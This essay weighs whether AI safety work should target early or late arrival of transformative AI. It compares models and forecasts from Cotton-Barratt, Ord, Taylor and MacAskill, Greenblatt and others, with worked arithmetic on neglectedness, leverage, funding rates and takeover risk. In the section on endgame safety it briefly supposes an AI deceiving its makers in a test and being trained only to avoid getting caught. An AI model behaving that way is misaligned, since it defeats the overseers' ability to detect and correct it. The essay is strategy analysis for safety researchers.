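| Total work, later ÷ soon | 5 | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Past work, later ÷ soon | 5 | 3 | 1 to 10 |

The researchers discussed the first ratio, but not the others, before giving their estimates. In the first model, the lowest estimates together make early work about an eighth as valuable as late work, and the highest make it about 150 times as valuable. Probably no one gave all the lowest or all the highest estimates, but Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion.

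Changing one estimate at a time is more informative. With the other two at their medians, the result still favours early work at the lowest probability ratio (2.6) and the lowest relevance ratio (1.1), but it favours late work at the lowest work ratio (0.46). Only the total amount of work could therefore reverse the result by itself. The early problem came out ahead as long as the late one would receive more than about three times as much work as the early one.

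Uncertainty about how much work the early problem will receive also increases the value of extra work. Suppose the total is equally likely to be 10 units or 190. An extra unit is worth 1/10 in the first case and 1/190 in the second, which averages to 1/19, the same as if the total were certain to be 19. Dividing by the average total, which is 100, would therefore undervalue the problem.

Cotton-Barratt concluded that neither problem was hundreds of times more important than the other, so an unusually good project on either would often beat a typical project on the other. He took the models as weak evidence for doing more about early arrival. He also suspected that people avoided this work for fear of looking silly if AI didn't come.

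### What is worth doing decades ahead

Cotton-Barratt's paper responded to a 2014 essay by his colleague Toby Ord, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, which mostly recommended leaving detailed research for later. Ord's main reason was nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing far in advance which work will be useful. Someone might spend a decade on a way to make self-improving AI safer, then discover that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Later researchers would also know more and have better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done decades too soon had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

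Other kinds of work are better done early. One is course setting, or checking whether the effort is heading in the right direction. A field wastes less work if it corrects its direction in its second year rather than its twentieth. Self-improvement, such as getting a degree or making an organisation more efficient, is also more useful early because people have longer to benefit from it. The same is true of growing the movement. Ord thought that an hour spent persuading others to join could produce a hundred hours of work later, until the movement had reached the people who were easiest to interest.

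At the time, a survey of 174 experts gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, or 2050 among a group of leading researchers. Ord therefore suggested spending about a decade, which has now passed, on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and doing more of the specific research in the decades after that. He later added a note accepting Cotton-Barratt's argument as a "major additional reason" to do some direct research sooner, as a hedge against early arrival.

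A hundredfold return from recruiting is much larger than the threefold advantage in Cotton-Barratt's first model, but growth in the field as other people join can cancel it. If the total amount of work has also grown a hundredfold, and returns are logarithmic, each hour the recruits work is worth a hundredth as much. Recruiting has a lasting advantage only if it makes the field grow faster than it otherwise would and the recruits are ready before AI arrives.

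Nearsightedness favours work on early arrival, but the problem early AI would pose was also hard to see in 2015. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not appear until 2017. Cotton-Barratt had suggested that people preparing for early arrival might need to assume what kind of AI would come, so that they could solve at least some cases. Anyone who did so could easily have chosen the wrong kind. The median relevance estimate of 1.5 was sensibly modest for a period of twenty years. AI that arrives in 2028 will probably have a lot in common with the models researchers can already test, so the estimate may be too low for that case.

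### What can wait

One argument for putting early arrival first is that work for an early AI has to happen now, while work for a late AI can be done later if AI has not arrived by then. Delaney similarly argues in *What timelines to act on* that people who prepare for early arrival will have time to change their plans if AI turns out to be further away, while those who prepare for late arrival may not have time if it comes early. Delaney makes an exception for efforts such as building a community, which take years and can't be rushed at the end.

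Funders can wait more easily than researchers, because a funder can invest this year's budget and spend a larger one in 2040, while a researcher can't save this year's work until then. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a model in which a funder should invest all its capital and not fund research yet if AGI is very unlikely this decade. Once the median date for AGI is within a few decades, the model has the funder start spending about 3% of its capital a year.

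Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, tentatively recommend that funders together spend at least 5% of their capital each year, compared with at most 3% in 2022. In their model, a funder can spend on research or on influence over AI developers, and unspent money grows. If the median date for AGI is 2030 and the problem is hard, the best rate for the rest of the decade is about 35% a year. They also tested whether funders who expect AGI soon should save their money in case it comes late, and found that this was only occasionally right. However, they acknowledge that their model handles other people's research poorly, and the amount of that research determines Cotton-Barratt's result.

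The case for waiting is weakest for serial work, in which each step has to finish before the next one starts. Ord compared it to a skyscraper, where builders have to finish one floor before starting the next, no matter how many builders there are. He was less certain about this than about his other points, because the examples he knew from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

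The harm from postponing serial work depends on how likely AI is to arrive between the original finish date and the delayed one. Suppose a line of research takes twenty years and can't go any faster. If a team starts it at the end of 2026, it will finish at the end of 2046, and there may be a 40% chance that AI hasn't arrived by then. If the team first spends five years preparing for early arrival, it will finish in 2051, when the chance may be 36%. The delay reduces the project's expected value by a tenth. For a ten-year project, the same delay might reduce the chance of finishing in time from 55% to 45%, a loss of almost a fifth. (These percentages are invented, but they are consistent with a wide forecast like Ord's.) Work on early arrival loses far more value from a five-year delay, since AI may have arrived by then. Serial work therefore weakens the claim that preparations for late arrival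 can wait, but doesn't refute it.

### Leaving safety work until the end

In *"Endgame safety" for AGI* (2023), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers a more extreme form of waiting. He uses "endgame safety" for work done at the last moment, when developers already have AI that could get out of control. Some of this work is unavoidable, because nobody can check a program for bugs before it exists. But he rejects the argument that researchers should save their effort for the endgame because they will understand AI better by then.

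He agrees that they will understand it better, but says they will also be in a hurry, because someone less careful may release a dangerous system if they don't release a safe one. Ten times as many researchers won't make progress ten times as fast. New concepts can take years to develop and more years for a scientific community to accept. The best people to hire will already have jobs, and the rest will need training. Seeing a failure also doesn't tell researchers how to fix it. If an AI deceives its makers in a test, they may end up training it to avoid getting caught, or find that they need a different design and have no time to start again.

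These points support starting difficult conceptual work now, whichever arrival date someone expects. They also challenge the premise that late scenarios will receive much more useful work. If most of the extra researchers in a late scenario join only in its last two years, they will do a lot of work but may still not complete the steps that have to be done in sequence. The amount of relevance-adjusted work, which is what r should measure, would then differ less between the two scenarios than the number of researchers does.

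A commenter on Byrnes's post gave another reason to doubt that more time means safer AI. If three companies have the best models and one of them concentrates on safety, about a third of automated research might be on safety. If five more companies with little interest in safety catch up over the next two years, the share falls to an eighth. The total amount of safety research could still rise, so this doesn't directly contradict Cotton-Barratt's premise, but the total may be the wrong measure if safety research has to keep pace with other research.

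### When AI does the research

These arguments from 2014 and 2015 don't account for AI systems doing some of the work themselves, as they now can. According to *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, people sometimes say that most of the relevant safety work will happen at "crunch time", just before AI becomes dangerous, and that work done now is marginal. Whether this claim undermines Cotton-Barratt's argument depends on whether AI's contribution to research is additive or multiplicative.

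Suppose people will do 1 unit of work on the early problem and 10 on the late one, as in the median estimate. If AI systems add 20 units to each, the totals become 21 and 30. The late problem then receives only 1.4 times as much work as the early one, and Cotton-Barratt's ratio falls from 3.3 to 0.22 × 1.5 × 1.4, or about 0.5. Since neither problem is neglected any more, work on the late one becomes more valuable because that problem is more likely.

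If AI instead makes each unit of human work 20 times as productive, the totals become 20 and 200. The late problem still receives 10 times as much, and the ratio stays at 3.3. Under logarithmic returns, the value of extra human work doesn't change either, because log(20 × r) = log 20 + log r, and log 20 is the same however much work people do.

AI labour would be additive if the systems could choose and do research without help, but closer to multiplicative if they needed people's ideas to build on. Nesov (2025) expects human ideas to matter, arguing in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that even a hopelessly incomplete line of research could be useful if AI arrives soon, because people could ask AI systems to continue it. Without that earlier work, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to investigate. He has in mind theoretical subjects such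 as decision theory, which human researchers might need decades to make practical.

If Nesov is right, work aimed at late arrival also has some value in the early scenario. Commenters on his post disagreed about how much. One warned that AI companies might never assign their systems to research their leaders don't respect. Another answered that outsiders could use publicly available models for that research. A third guessed that short timelines make long projects about ten times less useful, because time spent on distant theory is taken from work on systems that already exist.

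In the first model, late work is worth 1 and early work is worth 3.3. If 10% of late work carries over to the early scenario, its value rises to 1 + 0.1 × 3.3 = 1.33. About 70% would need to carry over for late work to match early work. Early work may also help in the late scenario, which would raise that threshold.

AI labour also can't remove every delay. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that economists' usual models wrongly assume that research can go as fast as anyone likes if enough researchers work on it at once. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers using today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. AI research has the same problem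 when one experiment depends on the result of another.

Trammell expects automated researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, so there may be a one-time jump in how much research can usefully happen in parallel. This would largely solve the hiring problem that worries Byrnes, and smarter systems might also need fewer attempts. The jump would help less with experiments that have to be run one after another, and probably least with work that depends on governments or the public changing their minds. People who want to leave some safety work for AI should therefore choose work that can be divided into many separate pieces.

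### "Soon" in 2015 and now

By "soon", Cotton-Barratt means by 2035. In 2015 that was the unlikely early scenario, and he used a 1% chance as an example when discussing how work on early arrival might look in hindsight. In August 2026, Ord told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that his median for transformative AI was still 2038, and that he couldn't rule it out within nine months. On that forecast, arrival by 2035 is only a little less likely than not. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts was already 2030 in March, so he considered arrival by 2035 more likely than not.

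Cotton-Barratt said that readers could move the dividing line without changing the structure of the model. For a planner at the end of 2026, "soon" could mean by the end of 2031 and "later" the fifty years after that. The table uses two illustrative sets of inputs. The wide forecast uses Ord's rough 20% chance of arrival within five years and a 60% chance for the later period. The fast forecast uses 75% and 20% for the same periods, loosely based on the November 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues. Both keep the 2015 median of 1.5 for relevance. Results above 1 favour work on early arrival.

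| | Wide forecast | Fast forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI soon ÷ chance of AI later | 0.33 | 3.75 |
| First model, late problem receives 10 times as much work | 5 | 56 |
| First model, AI adds 20 units to both (1.4 times as much) | 0.7 | 8 |
| Growth model, late problem has received 3 times as much work | 1 | 11 |
| Growth model, late problem has received half as much work | 0.17 | 1.9 |

Under the fast forecast, early work comes out ahead in every row because early arrival is so probable. In the first model, it would fall behind only if the early problem received more than five times as much work as the late one. Someone with this forecast hardly needs Cotton-Barratt's argument, because they already expect early arrival and can work on it for that reason.

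People with the wide forecast do need the argument, and in the first model its result depends on how much total work each problem will receive. Early work is better only if the late problem will receive more than twice as much as the early one. Two people who share Ord's forecast could still reach opposite conclusions if one expects AI to do most safety research and the other expects that research to depend on human ideas.

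The last row reflects a change since 2015. None of the five researchers then thought the early problem had received more work than the late one. Much of today's safety research studies existing language models, so the early problem may now have received more. If it has received twice as much, someone with the wide forecast should value recruiting for the late problem about six times as highly as recruiting for the early one.

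All five rows rest on the assumption that solving either problem would be equally valuable. Delaney weighs several other differences between early and late scenarios, leans slightly towards early ones, and suggests that people focus on roughly the 30th percentile of their forecast. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions whether early scenarios have a clear advantage.

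## Whether work does more good if AI arrives early

In a January 2026 research note for Forethought, Mia Taylor and the philosopher William MacAskill dropped Cotton-Barratt's assumption that success is equally valuable whenever AI arrives. They argue that the arrival date also affects how good the future will be if humanity keeps control of AI, so success in an early scenario may be worth less.

Their subject is leverage, which is the good a person can expect to do, using a given strategy, if a particular scenario comes about. It leaves out how likely the scenario is. A person deciding what to work on needs both:

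value of work aimed at a scenario = probability × leverage.

Suppose a researcher could do five times as much good if AI arrived next year as if it arrived around 2040, but thinks there is a 2% chance it arrives next year and a 40% chance it arrives around 2040. The relative expected good is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 for work aimed at next year and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for work aimed at 2040, which comes out ahead despite its lower leverage. This calculation already includes the probability of each scenario, so anyone who says that early scenarios have more leverage because AI will probably arrive early is counting that probability twice.

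### Three dates and two kinds of impact

Taylor and MacAskill describe three scenarios, in which AI can do all the research and development behind new AI systems by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very probably reaches that point first, and governments have no binding agreements about AI. In the 2035 scenario, people have lived with something like today's AI for a decade, and China has a substantial chance of leading. In the 2045 scenario, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead.

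They also expect AI to improve more slowly after it arrives if it arrives later. Better software, better chip designs and more chip factories can each speed up AI progress, and AI will probably automate the fastest of these first. An early takeoff would therefore come mostly from better software. Also, if each improvement is hard to make, AI will take longer both to reach full automation and to improve afterwards. A slower takeoff gives governments more warning and more time to use AI systems that people still control.

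Let S be the chance of avoiding an AI takeover, and V the value of the future if people avoid one. V runs from 0, the value of a future after a takeover, to 1, the value of the best achievable future. The expected value of the future is S × V, and small improvements add

ΔS × V + S × ΔV,

where Δ means "the change in". Taylor and MacAskill call the first product takeover impact: the reduction in takeover risk, multiplied by the value of the future that people save. The second is trajectory impact: the improvement in a future without takeover, multiplied by the chance of getting such a future. Someone who makes it harder to stage a coup with AI has this second kind of impact.

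### What a future without takeover is worth

To estimate V, Taylor and MacAskill each guessed four probabilities for each date and multiplied them. They assumed that nearly all the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible, and that humanity must avoid several failures to reach one. Fewer than 20 people might gain control of almost all the world's resources. A war or an engineered pandemic might cause extinction or permanently damage civilisation. Too few powerful people might have values that would lead somewhere good after careful thought. Finally, people might lock in their values too soon, fall for a false ideology, or fail to strike bargains with groups that want something else. Each probability in the table is conditional on humanity having avoided takeover and the failures in the rows above.

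| | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people in power with good values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
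| Value of the future without takeover | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

For 2027, Taylor's figures give 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.21. Even if humanity avoids takeover, then, Taylor gives it only about a one-in-five chance of a nearly ideal future. (Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16 instead of the published 0.14, but 2045 comes last either way.)

On Taylor's estimates, a future without takeover is worth 0.27 / 0.21 = 1.29 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one. Work in the 2027 scenario would therefore have to cut takeover risk by 1.29 percentage points to do as much good as a 1-point cut in the 2035 scenario. On MacAskill's estimates, the ratio is 0.068 / 0.044 = 1.54, so the cut in the 2027 scenario would have to be 1.54 points.

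That handicap is small next to the other uncertainties. In Cotton-Barratt's first model, with a wide forecast and ten times as much work going to the late problem, early work came out ahead by a factor of 5. Dividing by 1.29 or 1.54 reduces that to 3.9 or 3.2. The handicap matters more when work on the two problems is otherwise about equally valuable.

MacAskill's estimates of V are three to five times lower than Taylor's, mainly because he gives some weight to a very narrow idea of good values. This hardly affects the comparison between dates, since a factor that lowers the estimates for every date equally cancels out. It does affect the choice between raising the chance of avoiding takeover and raising V. Suppose that chance is 80% and V is 0.21. Raising the chance by one point adds 0.0021, while raising V by one point adds 0.008, nearly four times as much. With MacAskill's 0.044, raising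 V adds about 18 times as much. Nobody knows how much harder it is to raise V by a point, but someone who expects a mediocre future even without a takeover has a strong reason to look for ways to do it.

The estimates for particular dates depend heavily on uncertain guesses. Taylor and MacAskill say concentration of power is the main drawback of early arrival, but the chance of avoiding its extreme form rises by only about 4 to 6 points between 2027 and 2035. Most of the gain comes from the third and fourth rows, which also reflect milder concentrations of power. Taylor calls those figures "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is "particularly un-confident" about the fourth row. If Taylor had given 2027 the same figures as 2035 in those two rows, its value would have been 0.26 instead of 0.21, almost the same as 2035's.

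China accounts for much of the fall after 2035. Taylor puts the chance that China gains enough power to dominate every other country at 10%, 30% and 50% for the three dates, and the chance of extreme concentration if it does at about half. The chance that the United States becomes dominant falls from 85% to 55% to 35%, and the chance of a coup in a dominant United States falls from 22% to 10% to 7%. For 2035, the total risk is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.205, which leaves the 80% chance of avoiding extreme concentration shown in the table. If a dominant China carried half as much risk, the chance would be 87% for 2035 and 85% for 2045. With the other rows unchanged, 2035 would still rank first and 2045 last, but those rows partly depend on the same view of China.

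Taylor and MacAskill initially expected later arrival to be better, because early scenarios looked so chaotic. They warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. They consider the numbers less important than their conceptual point that people who want to prevent a takeover should ask what kind of future they would be saving.

### Different advice for researchers and funders

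The date also affects how much takeover risk a person can remove. If AI arrives later, money, staff and knowledge have more time to accumulate. According to the Forethought note, the effective altruism community, which supplies many of the people and much of the money for AI safety, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would multiply by between 2 and 6 from 2027 to 2035. But governments and other donors would also have had longer to act, so fewer excellent opportunities would remain. The risk would probably be lower too, leaving less of it to remove.

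Taylor and MacAskill think that researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start at once may well clear the 29% or 54% threshold, so they advise this group to concentrate on early arrival. They advise funders to focus on dates closer to 2035. If AI research is automated in 2027, skilled people will be in short supply, and nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on new projects without time to train staff. Over a longer period, funders can build up organisations gradually. They may also be able to use AI systems as researchers, running as many copies of a good one as they can afford.

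The funder's threshold is higher because money can grow. Suppose investments return 10% a year and a dollar buys as much risk reduction in 2035 as it does today. Then $1 million becomes about $2.14 million in eight years, and a grant aimed at 2027 has to achieve 2.14 × 1.29 ≈ 2.8 times as much per dollar to match one aimed at 2035 on Taylor's estimates, or 3.3 times on MacAskill's.

The 2027 scenario was nearly two years away when Taylor and MacAskill gave this advice, and by December 2026 it was 13 months away at most. A well-informed researcher with a two-year project has therefore lost most of their ability to affect the outcome in that scenario, but someone who can improve a company's security in three months can still do a lot.

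For work on the quality of the future, they tentatively recommend planning for arrival dates around 2045. They expect later arrival to carry less takeover risk, because society will have put more resources into the problem and learned more about it. A slower takeoff would also help people who use weaker, trusted models to supervise stronger ones. One serious counterargument they mention is that today's systems might be unusually safe, because learning from human writing gives them a good understanding of human values, which later systems might lack.

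This recommendation looks weak even if Taylor and MacAskill are right about the risk. Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 70% in the 2027 scenario and 90% in the 2045 one (both figures are invented). The same improvement to the future is then worth 0.9 / 0.7 = 1.29 times as much in the 2045 scenario. Someone who expects a quarter less influence by then would lose the whole advantage, and Taylor and MacAskill do expect influence to shrink. Many safety researchers now work at or with the leading AI companies, and they would find it harder to reach the people running a government project or a Chinese one. Better understanding and greater resources might make up for this, but the two authors are unsure.

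Delaney gives similar advice about careers. Staff at leading AI developers and people in key government posts should focus on very early arrival, and school pupils should focus on later dates, even if they all have the same forecast. Many people in AI safety are early in their careers and will have more influence in ten years than now.

### Greenblatt's case for early arrival

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks most of the field's available labour, weighted by quality, should focus on scenarios where AI arrives early. He argued this in a comment on the LessWrong copy of Ord's Forethought essay, which had encouraged more work that takes five years or longer to pay off.

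Part of his case is that work has more leverage if AI arrives early. Like Cotton-Barratt, he thinks early scenarios are neglected and easier to prepare for. He also thinks they are riskier, and that most kinds of work do more good in riskier worlds. People may plan better, too, when they picture something concrete and near. He gives no numbers for this, and he says the point about riskier worlds depends on his own view of how large the risks are.

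He also disagrees with Ord about probability. In spring 2026 he put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance within five years. Automated research could come some time before the wider transformation Ord has in mind, so the two forecasts conflict less than they seem to. But they differ greatly in how much leverage early work needs. At 50%, early and late arrival are equally likely, so early work does more good if it has any advantage in leverage. At 20%, late arrival is four times as likely, so early work needs four times the leverage to do as much good.

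Greenblatt's last point is that work aimed at early arrival generally transfers well to later scenarios, and that work aimed at late arrival transfers less well to early ones. This can greatly reduce the leverage that early work needs. Suppose early arrival has a 20% chance, and a unit of well-aimed work is worth 1.5 if AI comes early and 1 if it comes late. Early work keeps 70% of its value if AI turns out to be late, and late work keeps 20% of its value if AI turns out to be early. Then

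early work: 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.86

late work: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.86.

With those rates of transfer, early work breaks even at 1.5 times the leverage instead of 4 times. This may be the strongest part of Greenblatt's reply, because it helps people who reject his forecast. The rate of transfer depends on the type of work, though. Research on supervising today's models trains people who can later study other systems, as Taylor and MacAskill also point out. A detailed emergency plan for one company's current models would lose most of its value if that company had gone bankrupt by 2035.

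The counterargument Greenblatt took most seriously is close to the Forethought position. If a large share of effort should go to improving the future in ways other than preventing AI takeover, and that work does more good if AI arrives late, his conclusion would be wrong for much of the field. He leaned against both premises but said he was very uncertain.

### Early arrival as a reason to race

Greenblatt had added that work focused on early arrival seldom does much harm if AI comes late. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Ord's Forethought essay was sceptical. The commenter wrote that Anthropic and other companies argue they should get to the front and make AI safe because powerful AI could come soon, and that these companies then push the front forward.

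Another person replied that this didn't count against Greenblatt's advice, which wasn't addressed to people at AI companies. This person argued that the companies exist to build AGI and can't choose to go slower, so having a reasonable-sounding justification, or staff who care about humanity, doesn't change what they do. A third participant found this too strong. Employees may not see themselves as powerless, so the argument can still influence them, and they chose their jobs and keep choosing to stay. The third participant said the same of people who fund or support these companies in the hope of reducing risk.

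Economic theory gives the second commenter some support. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that choose between speed and safety. Above a certain market size, these firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Such firms would race with or without a story about safety. But in the model, other people could still change the result, since regulating resources or giving firms a way to bind themselves can make everyone better off under some conditions. A story about safety could therefore still do harm by persuading a legislator that regulation is unnecessary, or by persuading a talented engineer to join.

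The objection also shows that leverage is a limited guide, because it takes the scenario as given, while a company that builds AI faster makes the early scenario more likely. Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 70% in the 2027 scenario and 80% in the 2035 one. Using Taylor's values, the future is then worth 0.7 × 0.21 = 0.147 in the first and 0.8 × 0.27 = 0.216 in the second. Moving one percentage point of probability from 2035 to 2027 lowers the expected value of the future by 0.01 × 0.069 = 0.00069. If the 2027 scenario has a 30% chance, the company has to cut takeover risk there by about 1.1 points to offset that loss (0.3 × 0.011 × 0.21 = 0.00069). A safety researcher at a university, whose work doesn't bring AI closer, has no such loss to offset.

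The comparison with 2045 is less clear. With a 90% chance of avoiding takeover, Taylor's figures make 2045 worth 0.126, slightly less than 2027, while MacAskill's make it worth 0.039, against 0.031 for 2027. Taylor's low figure partly reflects the fear of Chinese dominance, which is also a common argument for racing. These estimates can't be used to judge whether that argument is right, because they already include a guess about it.

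Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, responds to this kind of criticism in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He says the "Race to the Top" he advocates means that a company can adopt responsible practices and make competitors copy them, not that it should rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. For example, when recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He admits to a "real tension", because a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field.

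That admission supports a good part of the commenter's complaint. However, Amodei now draws a different conclusion from rapid progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, he wrote that AI had been advancing so fast since about the summer that companies must improve its capabilities more slowly, so that work on the risks can keep up. He still opposes a complete pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The possibility that powerful AI will arrive soon is therefore a reason for speed only if a worse developer would otherwise build it first.

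### Working where success is in doubt

Greenblatt's claim that riskier worlds offer more leverage is true only up to a point. On the S-shaped curve that Shlegeris used, each unit of progress multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same amount. Suppose a research programme doubles the odds. If the chance of success was 95%, it rises by only about 2.4 percentage points. If it was 50%, the odds rise from 1:1 to 2:1 and the chance becomes 67%, a gain of 17 points. If it was 5%, the chance becomes 9.5%, a gain of 4.5 points.

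The curve's slope is p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of success. The slope is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0475 at 5% or 95%, so a small amount of work raises the chance of success about five times as much at 50% as at either of the other two.

This resolves an apparent contradiction in Delaney's 2026 list of reasons to focus on a particular arrival date. Under "firefighting", he suggests that people who think catastrophe is fairly unlikely should focus on early arrival, because most of the danger lies there. Under "playing to your outs", he suggests that people who think catastrophe is very likely should consider focusing on late arrival, because humanity has a better chance if AI arrives late.

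An optimist might give humanity a 70% chance of success if AI comes early and 97% if it comes late, while a pessimist might give 2% and 25%.

| | Chance of success if early | Slope | Chance of success if late | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 70% | 0.21 | 97% | 0.03 |
| Pessimist | 2% | 0.02 | 25% | 0.19 |

The optimist should work on early arrival, where the slope is about seven times as steep, and the pessimist should work on late arrival, where it is nearly ten times as steep. Each chooses the scenario where success is more in doubt. If both think early arrival has a 20% chance and late arrival 80%, the optimist's scores are 0.2 × 0.21 = 0.042 for early work and 0.8 × 0.029 = 0.023 for late work, so early work still scores higher. The pessimist's scores are 0.004 for early work and 0.15 for late work.

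The pessimist still favors work aimed at late arrival even if AI will probably arrive early. With a 75% chance of early arrival and a 20% chance of late arrival, work aimed at early arrival scores about 0.015 and work aimed at late arrival scores about 0.038. A pessimist and an optimist who agree on timelines can therefore disagree about what to work on. Arguing about timelines won't help them, so they would do better to discuss how hard the problem is.

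On Greenblatt's estimates, the curve favours work on fairly risky cases. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the risk of takeover at 7% in Plan A, his best case, and at 75% in Plan E, where almost nobody makes a serious effort to prevent it. The curve's slope is 0.07 at 7% risk and 0.19 at 75%. Greenblatt recommends concentrating on the intermediate Plans C and D. In Plan D, a small team inside a company has limited computing power for safety work, and its work could matter a great deal. In Plan E, hardly anyone is doing such work, so the first task is to create the political will for it.

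The slope can mislead people who are unsure how hard the problem is. Someone may put humanity's chance at 50% because the problem is equally likely to be easy, with a 99% chance of success, or nearly hopeless, with a 1% chance. The slope is 0.0099 in both cases, so the average is also 0.0099, not the 0.25 that the rule gives for a 50% chance. Extra work helps a lot at even odds only if success depends on how much work people do. Planners should ask what their uncertainty is about before applying the rule.

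Pessimists can also go wrong by pinning everything on one unlikely scheme. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022) warned against this when it applied the idea of "playing to your outs", from the card game Magic: The Gathering, to AI. A player who is losing badly should work out which cards could still win the game (the "outs") and play as if one of them will come up, even if that is unlikely. The essay also suggested that most of the effort might have to go into finding outs.

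Commenters doubted the analogy. Card players know what is in the deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might avoid an AI catastrophe. A person who sees only one way out may use that to justify a reckless plan that ruins other ways out they hadn't noticed. One of those could be that the situation is less dire than they think. One commenter also pointed out that it is much easier to devise a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem.

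People can also assume too many lucky breaks at once. If a plan needs late arrival, a cooperative government and an easy technical problem, and each has an independent 20% chance, the chance of getting all three is only 0.8%. It is more reasonable for a pessimist to plan around late arrival alone, which is the more likely outcome on Ord's forecast.

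## Planning for one date or for many

A pessimist who puts all their effort into late arrival is planning for a single date. Another person with the same forecast might look for a plan that works tolerably well whenever AI arrives. A large group can also have different people prepare for different dates.

Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early and an 80% chance of arriving late. A specialist achieves 1 unit of good if AI arrives when they prepared for it, and nothing otherwise. Preparing for late arrival is then worth 0.8 units on average, and preparing for early arrival 0.2. A generalist who achieves the same amount in both cases beats the late specialist only if that amount is above 0.8, so a compromise has to be nearly as good as specialising before one person should choose it. But if everyone in the field reasons this way, they will all prepare for late arrival, and nobody will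 be ready if AI comes early.

### Hedging and betting

Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* distinguishes hedging against early arrival from betting on it. Hedging means giving early arrival somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared then, while betting means staking most of one's effort on it. Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge much more than they do. He thinks people who already work on AI safety are hedging strongly, and he worries that they may have started betting. He isn't sure, because it is hard to know everything the field is doing, but he sees many more pleas for work aimed at very early dates than for work aimed at late ones.

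Part of his concern is that late AI would arrive in an unfamiliar world. If transformative AI comes in 2028, the United States will probably have the same president, and the leading companies and main technologies will be much the same. By 2035, a financial crash may have wiped out some of those companies. China may have a strong chip industry, built in response to American export controls. Unemployment may have passed 10%, and voters may care a great deal about AI. People who warned about AI in the 2020s may have lost credibility after years without transformative AI.

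Ord therefore advises people to be less keen on plans tailored to today's companies and officials, and less willing to compromise their values to please whoever is in charge. He told Wiblin, for example, that trying to build a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if AI were two years away, but could be the most important project of all if it were ten years away.

Ord also thinks the field undervalues work that takes five years or more to produce results, such as founding an organisation, finishing a doctorate or rising through a government department. After publishing *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, he assumed there was no time to write another. It takes about five years to plan a book, sell it to a publisher, write and print it, and reach enough readers to matter. But he gives transformative AI only about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years,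 so a new book would keep about 80% of the value it would have with no deadline.

Ord's forecast gives AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years, so a five-year project has to be only 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as good as one that pays off immediately. If the chance were 75%, the project would have to be 4 times as good. Ord guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years, it will remain their best about half the time after they account for the chance that AI arrives first, because people's best options are often several times better than their second best.

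Ord's examples of long projects are impressive successes. He and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have joined. But many new organisations fail, so a person comparing a start-up with a job should use the average result of similar start-ups, which will be much lower than Ord's.

According to the interview summary in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), people also avoid long projects because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of their work obsolete. Ord replies that feeling like a "chump" doesn't show that the decision was wrong. Wrongly avoiding a long project also does harm, but the harm is less visible because an author who never starts a book doesn't find out what it would have achieved.

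Ord proposes that individuals specialise while the field as a whole covers every plausible date. People who can achieve something now should carry on, and people with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years shouldn't abandon it. This raises the question of how many people should prepare for each date.

### Dividing a field's effort

Cotton-Barratt's argument for logarithmic returns gives a simple answer. Let p be the probability of early arrival, T the total effort and x the part of it that goes to early arrival. If the two scenarios are alike in every other way, the field should choose x to maximise

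p × log(x) + (1 − p) × log(T − x).

An extra unit of effort is worth p / x in the early scenario and (1 − p) / (T − x) in the late one. If one of these is larger, the field can gain by moving effort towards it. The best division is where they are equal, which gives

x = p × T.

Each scenario should therefore receive effort in proportion to its probability. If early arrival has a 20% chance, it should receive 20 out of 100 units of effort.

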